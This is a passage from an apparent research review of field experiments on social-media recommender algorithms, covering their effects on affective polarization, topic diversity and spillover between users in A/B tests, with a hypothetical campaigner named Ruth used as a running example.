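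Users also reported slightly worse experiences. The decline was clearest with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both insert posts from accounts people don't follow. Diverse Approval also inserts such posts but had almost no effect on user experience, so unfamiliar sources can't be the whole reason. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own paper, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side may be dispiriting, and acknowledges that the rankers never had proper user testing.

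The combined results showed no significant change in well-being, empathy with the other party, or support for political violence. News knowledge did not improve either, even among people who received Add News.

### Removing hostility from a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested hostility more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. Their 1,256 participants used X in a browser for ten days in the summer of 2024, with an ordinary feed for the first three. After that, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It flagged posts that had at least four.

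The extension moved flagged posts far down one group's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. Afterwards, people in this group felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In a parallel experiment, the extension added flagged posts that matched the participant's own politics. Exposure rose by 23%, and feelings towards the other party cooled by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79).

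Each interval comes close to zero, but two separate experiments with opposite treatments and opposite results are more convincing than either alone. In surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when hostile posts were pushed down. This effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment ended, and nobody measured how long the warmer feelings lasted. Time spent on X and rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

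In the second experiment, hostile posts from people's own side were enough to make them colder towards the other side. This suggests that ranking such posts lower could be another way to treat a closed group. If Ruth's fellow campaigners often call grid engineers liars, ranking those posts lower might improve her feelings about engineers more than adding the engineer's posts would.

Brady's diversified-extremity feed was a milder version of this treatment. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), 2,000 US partisans on Bluesky used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and the diversified feed gave less weight to extreme political users, reduced toxic posts and favoured constructive ones. Compared with the engagement feed, the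 diversified feed showed about 6–7% less moralised, emotional and group-against-group content. Its users got a more accurate idea of what others considered acceptable in political discussion, but their animosity did not change significantly. The researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.20 SD, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as the Ranking Challenge's.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users how they felt after reading particular tweets. Tweets picked by the engagement-based algorithm left users with a worse view of their political out-group than tweets from the newest-first timeline did. This finding doesn't show whether such immediate reactions add up to a lasting change.

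*Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes an online experiment that supports the same conclusion. A thousand Americans stated their beliefs on six topics before and after reading three short posts. Posts approved by readers' own political side polarized them most, while posts approved by both sides increased agreement in some cases. Readers nevertheless rated the polarizing feeds as more insightful, so a platform that relied on user ratings could choose a more polarizing ranking algorithm.

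### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A platform could also try to open a closed group by switching off personalised ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to either X's algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed of followed accounts for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

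Switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD more conservative (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose from 19.6% to 25.2%. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift. Affective polarization did not change in either case.

The asymmetry may arise because people who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts it helped them find. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts and more posts by political activists, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The newest-first feeds of people who had switched then included those activists' posts too, and contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

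If X's recommendations introduced Ruth to half of the campaigners she follows, she would likewise still follow all of them after switching the recommendations off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why Meta's 2020 tests of a newest-first feed found no political effects. In their own study, however, people had chosen their original settings themselves, and those who preferred the newest-first feed may also react differently to political content. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but could not adjust for personality.

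### Balanced and slanted video recommendations

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube whose recommendations they could fully control. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of the experiments, viewers chose each new video from four suggestions. A slanted recommender offered three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a balanced recommender offered two from each side.

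Compared with balanced suggestions, slanted ones raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. If people had picked at random, the difference would have been about 12 points for both groups. Under both recommenders, viewers chose videos from their own side more often than chance would predict, so even those given balanced suggestions did not watch a fully balanced set.

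Attitudes hardly moved, although the experiments could detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted suggestions made conservatives' views more conservative by 0.03, and those of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and it made no difference whether the videos grew more extreme.

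Sessions averaged 23 minutes, so the results show little about years of viewing.

### Whether opposing content backfires

Some of the mathematical models assume that opposing content backfires, pushing people further from the views it expresses. Among these experiments, only Bail's found a clear backfire, and only among Republicans.

The later results show little sign of backfire. On Facebook, people saw about a third more cross-cutting content for three months, and neither their hostility towards the other party nor their extremity measurably increased. X's algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, and Democrats' views changed little. In the YouTube experiments, the few significant differences between recommenders were in the opposite direction to backfire, with people who received more opposing videos ending up slightly less conservative.

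Backfire is therefore unlikely to be the usual response, which weakens the case for models in which distant views always repel people. It could still occur with particular messengers. Bail's participants followed a stream of posts from partisan figures, whereas Levy used news outlets and the Ranking Challenge filtered out much of the most partisan material. On Facebook, the extra cross-cutting posts came largely from friends, groups and Pages that people already followed, and most were not about politics. We therefore can't tell from these later tests how Ruth would react to daily posts by the wind industry's most combative spokesperson.

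The Facebook team found no backfire in its subgroups either. But it compared broad categories, such as ideology and digital literacy, so it could have missed a backfire in a small group that strongly distrusts outsiders.

People can dislike opposing content without their views moving further from it. Of the five rankers, Add News had the worst effect on users' experience but also the largest estimated reduction in polarization, so a platform that measured only satisfaction would have judged it a failure.

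### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Length of treatment | Change in what people saw | Feelings between parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | A third less content from like-minded sources | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Up to 6 months | Five different rankers | 0.03 SD less polarized | Not a main outcome |
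| X, 2024 | 1 week | 91% fewer hostile political posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | Not a main outcome |
| Bluesky, 2024 | 8 weeks | 6–7% less divisive content | No significant change | No detectable change |
| X, 2023 | 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | No measurable change | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Copy of YouTube, 2021–22 | One session | Slanted suggestions instead of balanced ones | Little or no change | Mostly no change |

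The difference between the two results is probably real, not a matter of precision. Although the Facebook researchers' general bounds of 0.1 SD don't rule out an effect of 0.03 SD, the size found in the Ranking Challenge, they report that their sample could detect a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD. They would probably have detected an effect as large as the Ranking Challenge's.

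One week of treatment on X changed people's feelings and three months on Facebook did not, so duration does not explain the difference. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after treatment ended and may have measured an effect that would soon have faded, but the Facebook surveys were done during treatment, so a short-lived effect could have shown up there too. No experiment lasted long enough to test the effects of years in a narrow feed.

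The number of political posts that changed is a better explanation. For the median Facebook user, only about 7% of posts were political. At that rate, only three or four of the 51 like-minded posts removed from a typical participant's feed each day were about politics. In the 2024 experiment on X, about a third of the posts people saw were political, partly because the researchers had screened out users with very little political content. Participants saw roughly 17 hostile posts a day before the treatment, which removed about 15 of them. The Facebook treatment removed just over one uncivil post a day.

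These figures also fit the idea that a post's hostility matters more than its source. Facebook changed the sources a lot but the tone very little, and people's feelings stayed the same. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by hostility, whichever side they came from, and feelings improved. Brady's feed cut divisive content only slightly and had no significant effect on animosity. The Ranking Challenge team gives a similar explanation for why its results differed from those of the Meta studies, which added content from the other side without choosing content likely to bridge the divide.

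Hostility is the best-supported explanation for the differing results, but probably not the only one. Of the two Uprank rankers, the one that also pushed down hostile posts had nearly three times the estimated effect, although the difference could be chance. Add News is harder to explain, because it did about as well without removing any hostile posts. It may have diluted them, or reliable news may have a benefit of its own.

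The effect may also depend on the platform. When Stray and colleagues excluded everyone who had used X before the treatment, the effect on polarization fell from 0.027 to 0.015 SD and was no longer significant. When they excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, it stayed at 0.027, so the evidence that X was responsible for the effect is mixed.

How much content people already see from the other side could be especially important for closed groups. Facebook participants with the ordinary feed already got a fifth of their content from the other side. In Chitra and Musco's model, the first few links between groups have most of the effect, so adding more to a feed like that should achieve little. Ruth starts with almost none, and neither the model nor the experiment rules out a larger effect on her. The experiments also treated scattered individuals, so they cannot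 show effects on non-participants, and participants' friends mostly kept posting what they always had. Changing the recommendations of a whole closed group would also change what its members share with one another, and no experiment of this kind has tested that.

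## Field experiments that widened topics and sources

Live tests can also measure whether people see and read about a wider range of subjects, regardless of whether their opinions change. The tests below count topics or product categories, not viewpoints.

### Articles from friends or from an algorithm

One of the largest tests ran for two weeks in January 2022 on WeChat's Top Stories channel, which recommends articles. In *Algorithms vs. Peers*, Huang, Ji and Lin (2025) randomly divided 2,141,267 users into three equal groups. The first got articles chosen by an algorithm. The second got articles their contacts had endorsed, with the contacts' names attached as a "social cue". The third also got articles their contacts had endorsed, but without the names.

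WeChat gives each article one main topic out of 60. Huang and colleagues compared each article's topic with the topics the user had clicked on in the previous month to calculate two scores. Non-redundancy is 1 if the topic is new to the user and 0 otherwise. Marginal diversity is the change in the entropy of the user's clicks if they read the article. For a reader with nine clicks on sport and three on education, another sport article lowers entropy by 0.02 nats, another education article raises it by 0.05, and a first article on religion raises it by 0.23. Only the religion article counts as non-redundant. The average user had clicked on 12.5 articles that month, so some "new" topics were probably old interests that had not come up for a few weeks.

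Articles from contacts were about 1.3 percentage points more likely to be on a new topic than articles from the algorithm. But among the articles people clicked on, the share on new topics was 2.8 points higher with the algorithm than with contacts who weren't named. Naming the contacts raised the share for their articles by only 0.7 points.

People in all three groups preferred familiar topics, and the odds of a click were about half as high for an article on a new topic. The algorithm improved the odds for new topics, relative to familiar ones, by about 10%, and contacts' names improved them by 3.5%. The algorithm probably helped more because it picks new-topic articles that suit the user in some other way, whereas contacts share what they themselves find interesting. The order of the articles may also have helped, because the algorithm put the most relevant ones first, while contacts'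 articles appeared newest first.

Every subgroup that Huang and colleagues examined clicked on more new topics with the algorithm. The gain was largest among men, middle-aged people and those with many contacts, while names helped most among women, older people and those with few contacts. The algorithm showed relatively more novelty to younger users and those with few contacts, but these were not the groups whose clicks changed most.

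These averages may not apply to Ruth. The typical WeChat user has relatives, colleagues and old classmates whose interests differ, but nearly all of Ruth's contacts are campaigners, so the articles they share might be less novel than those an algorithm recommends. Two of the three researchers list an affiliation with Tencent, which owns WeChat.

### Small gains on large platforms

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows people random videos to find interests that its recommender has missed. With a small fixed probability, the software picks one video at random from the full pool and inserts it at a random place in the feed. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's reactions to these videos to train a recommender with two neural networks. The first learns from ordinary viewing records, and the second learns from the random videos and produces the final scores. Because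 random data are scarce, the second network also learns to imitate the first network's internal representation, but only on examples where the first network predicts better.

This approach addresses a problem with tests on recorded clicks, which penalise a recommender for suggesting items the previous recommender never showed. On a public set of music ratings, when the songs were random, the method raised the chance of ranking a song the user liked above one they disliked from 64.6% to 68.4%. When users had chosen the songs themselves, accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 65.4%. It would have fallen to 62.9% without the imitation step.

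Kuaishou then tested the system live on 10% of its user traffic:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | +0.069% | 0.01% to 0.13% |
| Retention score | +0.029% | 0.005% to 0.055% |
| Active interests per user | +0.097% | 0.01% to 0.18% |
| Concentration on a few categories | −0.083% | −0.15% to −0.02% |
| Completed plays | +0.277% | 0.11% to 0.45% |
| Watch time | +0.075% | −0.06% to 0.20% |

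On a platform with 400 million daily users, a 0.07% gain would mean about 280,000 more people every day. Zhang and colleagues explain that most changes to a mature recommender have no effect on retention or make it worse. Fifty changes with gains of this size would together raise daily use by about 3.5%.

The change is a very small step toward opening cocoons. If the average user had ten active interests, a rise of 0.097% would give about one user in a hundred an eleventh. Even that may not mean broader taste. A category counts as an active interest once a user has given it enough positive feedback within a week, so people who watch more videos reach that threshold in more categories. Completed plays rose nearly three times as much as active interests. The drop in concentration is better evidence that the feed itself became more varied.

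Dewu, a Chinese shopping app with tens of millions of users, adds variety when it gathers candidate items. In *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs*, Yong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model infer new interests from a user's age, gender and recent searches. The model first infers the need behind a search, then other things that might meet that need. A search for hiking boots could suggest a wish to be outdoors, which could lead to cameras or tents. The system infers up to 16 interests per user and fetches 40 items for each interest, which then compete with candidates from the existing sources.

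In a test on 10% of users, the "novelty rate" rose by 4.62% for items shown and by 4.85% for items clicked. An item is novel if its broad category does not appear among the user's last 200 clicks, a much stricter standard than WeChat's. The paper does not specify whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. The control group's rate for items shown was 14.24%, so a relative increase would bring it to 14.9% and an increase in points to 18.9%. The 18.9% figure fits better with the paper's other results, because novelty was 26.53% for the new source and 16.17% for the others, and a mixture of the two can't be below 16.17%.

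The 16.17% is notable because the existing sources also became more novel than the control group's feed. Yong and colleagues think clicks on unfamiliar items gave the existing sources new interests to learn from. If so, the feedback loop that narrows feeds can also widen them, and a small intervention could have effects beyond the items it adds.

The number of broad categories people clicked on rose by only 0.21%, though, so users may have replaced old categories with new ones more often than they widened their range. The share of visitors who clicked on anything rose by 0.07%, the same as Kuaishou's figure for daily users, but the two figures measure different things. Yong and colleagues don't report confidence intervals or how long the test ran.

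All four ConAlign researchers worked at Kuaishou, one of them as an intern, and four of the five researchers on the other paper worked at Dewu. They tested their own systems on data that outsiders cannot check, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures.

### Personalisation and AI answers on news sites

Personalisation can widen a feed if the alternative is to show everyone the most popular stories. Aftenposten, a Norwegian newspaper, tested this on about 58,000 subscribers for 34 days from November 2023. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) compared the newspaper's usual ranking, based on popularity, recency and past click rates, with one in which a personal relevance score made up 20% of the total score. Editors still placed the top four stories by hand.

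With the personalised ranking, readers scrolled past 12% fewer articles and clicked on 1% more. Both exposure and clicks spread more evenly across the paper's sections. The Gini index, which is 0 when every section gets the same amount and near 1 when a few sections get almost everything, fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for exposure and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks.

The index combines all readers before comparing sections, so it cannot show whether any one reader's news became more varied. If half the readers saw only sport and the other half only culture, the two sections would be equal. Personalisation could therefore have improved the score while narrowing individual feeds. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, which owns the newspaper and kept the new ranking after the test.

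Holzleitner and colleagues also describe a 2019 trial in which a Dutch financial newspaper pursued an editorial value more directly. For ten days, a recommender gave about half of 1,108 readers more recent articles. Their recommendations became more diverse and no less accurate, but a modest loss of accuracy could easily have gone undetected with so few readers.

A larger experiment changed search instead of the front page. In October and November 2024, *The Washington Post* showed some readers an AI-written answer above the normal search results, with links to up to five of its articles. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers, 10,922 of whom got the answers. The researchers did not help run the test and do not work for the newspaper.

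They sorted the articles into 58 topics and treated the 14 with the most readers as shared ground. Each answer counted as one article, with the average topics of the articles it cited. Reading became more varied by this measure. The effective number of topics per reader, which is the number of equally read topics that would give the same entropy, rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The share of reading on the ten most popular topics fell from 41% to 37%. Readers also had more in common:

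| | Normal search | AI answers: answers and articles | AI answers: articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers reached by a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% | 35.1% |
| Amount on widely read topics, per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 | 0.69 |
| Amount on other topics, per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.76 |

Variety and common ground could both rise because the total grew by 82%. The amount on widely read topics rose by 69%, but the amount on other topics nearly doubled, so widely read topics made up a smaller share of a larger total.

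Almost all of this growth comes from counting answers that the site displayed. If only opened articles count, widely read topics reached slightly fewer readers than before, and the typical reader's range of topics did not change significantly. Opened articles still shifted towards less popular topics.

Counting each answer as a full article is debatable, since the answers averaged roughly 120 words and the articles were about ten times as long. Measured in words, the total rose by 14%. When Lee and colleagues counted each answer as half an article, the gain on widely read topics fell from 69% to about 35%. Readers probably read at least some of the answers, since they spent 58% more time on search pages.

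The average also overstates how much more alike the newspaper's readers became. Average similarity between two readers' topics nearly tripled, from 0.026 with normal search to 0.068 with AI answers, but any pair in which one person had read nothing counts as zero. About 60% of readers with normal search had some recorded reading, compared with 89% of those with AI answers. Among pairs in which both people had read something, similarity rose by about a fifth, from about 0.07 to 0.086.

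### Turning personalisation off

Experiments on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, removed personalisation altogether. The first ran for four weeks in June 2022. Gao (2022) registered it as *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* and planned three groups of 75. One group would use Douyin as usual, one would log out so that the algorithm stopped working, and one would not use the app.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports that people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less after the experiment ended. They also reported working or studying more efficiently and took a more negative view of the app. Opinion polarisation did not change in either treated group. This is only weak evidence that the treatments had no effect on polarisation, because an experiment with 75 people per group can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.46 standard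 deviations, some 15 times the effect of the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

*A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) describes a repeat that began in December 2024 with 750 planned participants. The repeat could detect differences as small as about 0.25 standard deviations, which is an improvement but still a large difference. Its registry entry lists no results. The plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, measures polarization with four questions, such as whether success comes from hard work or from luck and connections, and tracks app use for four weeks after the treatment.

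The variety of videos people saw is not among the listed outcomes of either experiment. A logged-out feed could be broader than a personalised one, or it could show everyone the same popular items, as Aftenposten's popularity-based ranking tended to do. The results are therefore evidence about the effects of losing a personalised feed, but not about the effects of getting a more varied one. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025), a two-week TikTok trial with 612 people in the EU, likewise focused on mental health, problematic use and political polarization.

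The fall in use is still a warning for platforms. If a diversifying recommender weakens personalisation enough, the people it is meant for may leave before they discover anything new. But the Douyin users cut back after they were free to return to their personalised feeds, so the fall may have been due more to a broken habit than to a dull feed.

### Shown variety and read variety

Showing people more varied recommendations does not guarantee that they will read more widely. On WeChat, the feed with more new topics led to fewer clicks on those topics. At Aftenposten, the Gini index fell for both exposure and clicks, but it fell more than three times as far for exposure.

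*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compared 95,143 items recommended by a mobile news app over six months with users' 17,512 clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommendations but 69% of clicks. Looking only at the recommendations would have made users' reading seem much more varied than it was.

Part of this gap arises because users click on fewer items than they are recommended. A user's 100 recommendations can span ten or more categories, but five clicks can cover five at most. Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of each user's recommendations, each the same size as the user's number of clicks. Before the correction, the average gap in entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.29. Afterwards it was 0.03 among users with at least five clicks and 0.01 among those with at least ten.

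The gap remained on a second measure. Among the 251 users with the fullest records, the largest category's share was about 7 percentage points higher in clicks than in equally small samples of recommendations. Both results can be right because Park's scaled entropy detects uneven reading but misses a drop in the number of categories. It is entropy divided by the maximum for the categories in a user's sample, so five clicks on sport and five on politics score a perfect 1, as do ten recommendations spread evenly over five categories.

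Only 11% of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's recommendation list, and even those users may have found the article elsewhere in the app. About 65% of all clicks came through headline sections. The results therefore don't show that users rejected the variety they were offered. On an app like this one, a platform could completely diversify the recommendation list without changing most of what users read.

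An experiment can avoid the counting problem by comparing the clicks of treated and untreated users, because small numbers affect both groups in the same way. This is one reason to trust the modest changes in clicks at Aftenposten more than a raw comparison of what one group saw with what it read.

### Closed groups inside the averages

None of these tests selected people for belonging to a closed sub-network, and an average over all users could hide a large effect on those who do. If 1% of Kuaishou's users belonged to closed sub-networks, and the new recommender gave them 10% more active interests while changing nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by 0.1%, almost exactly what Kuaishou measured. The average would also rise by 0.1% if every user gained 0.1%, or if people in closed sub-networks gained nothing and everyone else gained slightly more than 0.1%.

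Platforms could distinguish these cases by reporting results for closed groups separately, for viewpoints as well as topics. WeChat's breakdown by number of contacts is not a substitute, because contact counts don't show whether someone is in a closed group. Like the political experiments, these tests treated scattered individuals rather than whole groups.

Few of the tests followed people after the treatment ended. Dewu's result shows why this matters, because its other recommendation sources seemed to pick up the interests that the new source had introduced. Dewu could test whether those interests last by switching the new source off for half of the users who had it and checking whether their remaining recommendations and their clicks stayed as varied as before.

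## Evidence of spillover on live platforms

Most live tests of a recommender randomly assign individual users to the old or new version. The comparison works if changing one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. But users in the two groups follow one another, read the same authors and get recommendations from a model trained on data from all of them, so the new version can also affect users assigned to the old one. Statisticians call this interference.

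### How interference distorts a comparison

Suppose a platform tests a recommender that promotes posts from outside each user's community. Before the test, everyone reads one such post a day. The new recommender adds two for the people who get it. The shared model also learns from their clicks which outside posts are worth showing. This would add one more post a day for every user if all users were treated, and half a post if half were. A full rollout would therefore raise reading by three posts a day, from one to four.

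When half the users are treated, treated users read 3.5 outside posts and untreated users read 1.5. The platform therefore measures an effect of two posts, a third less than the true effect of three. It also misses the spillover, because its analysts assume that untreated users would normally read 1.5.

Competition biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 authors get 1,000 views each and the platform boosts half of them. If the boosted authors rise to 1,200 views and the others fall to 800, the measured gain is 400 views per author. Boosting all 100 would gain them nothing, because the total number of views is fixed. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) gives a related example, in which creators' exposure is capped and views from treated users leave less for everyone else.

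Randomising viewers can also hide effects on authors completely. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), which describes experiments at LinkedIn, points out that creators respond to the combined feedback of treated and untreated viewers. If half of the grid engineer's readers are treated, about half of every other author's readers are too, so there is no untreated author to compare the engineer with.

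*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows mathematically that interference can even reverse a test's result. Suppose the old recommender always shows whatever has done best so far, while the new one gives some places to unfamiliar posts to find out who likes them. Both models train on all the clicks. The old recommender can then show the posts that the new one found people like, without having to try the ones they don't. It therefore gets more clicks and looks better, although it would do worse alone. A recommender that diversifies by exploring could lose a test in this way. If a recommender explores too much, however, the test still gets the direction of the difference right.

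### Designs that can detect spillover

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, compare several alternatives. In their model, each user's outcome depends on their own treatment and on data from other users, with more weight on data from similar users. The example above fits this model and gives these results, in outside posts read per day:

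| Design | Treated users | Untreated users | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of users, one by one | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The same, but each version trains only on its own users' data | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Half of communities, if 80% of the learning stays inside a community | 3.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| True effect (everyone treated or nobody treated) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Training a separate model on each group's data protects the untreated group from spillover, but each model then learns from half as many people. Randomising whole communities leaves only the error caused by learning across communities, which here is a fifth of the original error. Closed groups suit this design because they have few links to outsiders. But the platform needs many communities, because treating one group of 10,000 people gives far less statistical certainty than treating 10,000 people individually.

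Platforms can also run mixed experiments, which randomise some users individually and others in clusters, as *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes. In the example, the platform could detect the interference from the gap between the two estimates (2.0 and 2.8).

Another option is to vary the share of users treated. With 10% treated, treated users would read 3.1 outside posts and untreated users 1.1. With 50% treated, the figures would be 3.5 and 1.5. The difference is two posts in both cases, so the spillover shows up only in the rise among untreated users. A platform would have to test the different shares at the same time in separate regions, because otherwise a seasonal change could look like spillover.

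Li and colleagues propose a similar check for reversed results. Platforms often move users to a new version in stages. If average results across all users get worse because more people are moved to the version that seems better, that version was probably benefiting from discoveries made through the other one.

A platform can measure competition between creators by randomising both creators and viewers, and showing treated viewers only posts by treated creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses from this restriction at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The experiment kept the recommender the same for everyone and the share of viewers at 10%, but cut the share of creators whose posts those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Time spent on exploration content (new posts from creators the viewer has no connection to) fell by 12.3%. Losses across the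 whole feed were about a tenth as large.

Shen and colleagues explain the loss by assuming that the recommender shows the best match it can find. If a few posts suit a viewer far better than the rest, keeping only a fraction $p$ of the posts loses roughly

$$L(p) = 1 - p^{1/\alpha}$$

of the best match's quality, where a lower $\alpha$ means that the best posts stand out more. With $\alpha = 15$, keeping 10% of posts costs 14%, whether the platform has ten thousand suitable posts or ten million. If the best posts stand out less, the loss shrinks as the platform grows.

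This drawback matters for diversity tests because they try to promote unfamiliar posts. The design could also break up the group under study. If it applied to accounts that users follow, Ruth would see posts from only about 15 of her 150 campaigners in an arm with 10% of creators.

LinkedIn uses a less drastic design, the ego-cluster, which samples creators and gives everyone in a creator's audience the same treatment as far as possible. Creators with overlapping audiences are hard to separate, so the sample tends to be unrepresentative and LinkedIn reweights the results. Ruth's group would be a difficult case, because nearly all the campaigners share the same followers.

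### What live platforms have tested

None of the studies below gave a closed group more varied recommendations and then measured the effect on outsiders. Some changed one kind of variety, and others are analogies that show how an effect might spread.

| Route | What changed | Whose outcomes researchers measured | Relation to diversifying recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | More recent posts in some countries | Users in treated and untreated countries | Partial test (newer posts, not posts from other groups) |
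| Shared model | A boost for sleep reminders | Treated users | Analogy |
| Creators | No videos from some very popular creators | Treated users, as viewers and uploaders | Partial test (less popular creators) |
| Creators | Half of small creators' videos removed | Treated viewers | Reverse test (fewer niche videos) |
| Creators | A boost for small creators | Creators | Partial test (less popular creators) |
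| Contact between communities | Links, replies and surges of newcomers | Members and newcomers | Analogy |
| Other platforms | No YouTube recommendations for some videos | People sharing videos on Twitter and Reddit | Analogy |

### Spillover through the shared model

The most direct evidence comes from Brennan and colleagues' analysis of a test on a large recommender. The platform assigned a quarter of countries to a version that promoted recently published content. Randomising by country kept most friends in the same group, which limited spillover through personal contact. Engagement with recent content also rose in untreated countries, and rose more where people had previously engaged with the same content as people in treated countries.

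This is what we would expect if the model learned from treated users which new posts were good and then recommended them elsewhere. In treated countries, overlap with other treated countries made almost no difference, which counts against the simple alternative that countries with similar tastes were all turning to newer content anyway. Brennan and colleagues still caution that their before-and-after analysis is not rigorous causal evidence.

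*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how a small intervention can change what a recommender does later. A Chinese short-video platform asked 28 celebrities to record videos reminding viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users, and stopped the boost for each user once one reminder appeared. About 18% of treated users saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

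Treated users' late-night use went up by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign, while the increase in total use disappeared after about six weeks.

The researchers attribute this to "forced exploration". The recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced new clicks and viewing times, which changed what the recommender showed those users. Over the next eight weeks, games took up 3.9% more of treated users' recommendations than of the control group's, and anime 2.5% more, while books took up 2.4% less and cars 1.8% less. The gains were generally larger in categories that celebrity fans had already watched.

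Some details fit this explanation less well. Celebrity content gained only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than games. The platform's recommender also uses the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix for that reason alone. The estimated effect is also surprisingly large. Among people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, late-night use rose by 93%, although the boost gave each of them only one video.

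If the explanation is right, a few outside posts could have a lasting effect on Ruth's recommendations, but only if the recommender had underestimated her interest in them. Users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content seemed to respond more than those who had seen very little, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. If Ruth scrolls past the engineer's post, that may only strengthen the recommender's prediction that she wants campaign posts.

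The sleep-reminder experiment did not measure spillover to untreated users. The researchers expect that it was small, because only a tenth of users were treated and the boost affected about one in 400 of their daily recommendations. They also argue that any spillover would have moved the control group in the same direction, making their estimates too low. The experiment is therefore evidence that a recommender learns from an intervention, while the evidence that such learning can reach other people comes from the country test.

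### Effects on creators and what they post

Recommending less popular creators to users can encourage those users to post more. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, ran an experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. The platform picked 15% of its most popular creators at random and stopped recommending their videos to a tenth of users for eight days. The average popularity of the creators recommended to those users fell by about a quarter. These users spent 1.34% less time watching than the control group but uploaded 2.71% more videos.

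Zeng and colleagues suggest that people are less willing to post when their feeds are full of stars, because the competition looks too strong. The extra videos may have caused spillover, since anyone on the platform could see them. If treated users normally upload as much as everyone else, the experiment increased the platform's total supply by about 0.27%. The withheld creators also could not be recommended to a tenth of the audience.

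*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, analysed two experiments from 2022 on creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who make up about 99% of creators on the platform. In the first, the platform removed half of these creators' videos from the pool it could recommend to some viewers. Average watching time rose by 0.33%, but it fell among the most active viewers, who prefer more variety. This result and Zeng's both suggest that favouring lesser-known creators somewhat reduces viewing time on a platform, though perhaps not among its most active viewers.

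In the second experiment, the platform boosted some small creators, who got 266% more exposure than the control group and uploaded 5.87% more videos. This is a modest response to nearly four times the exposure, and it may be an overestimate because boosted videos displace others. If creators in the control group lost views and posted less as a result, part of the difference comes from their decline.

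The engineer would probably count as a small creator, so readers from Ruth's group might encourage more posts about the grid. But these experiments increased exposure in general, not to people likely to be hostile, so they don't show whether an author would keep posting if many of the new readers replied with abuse.

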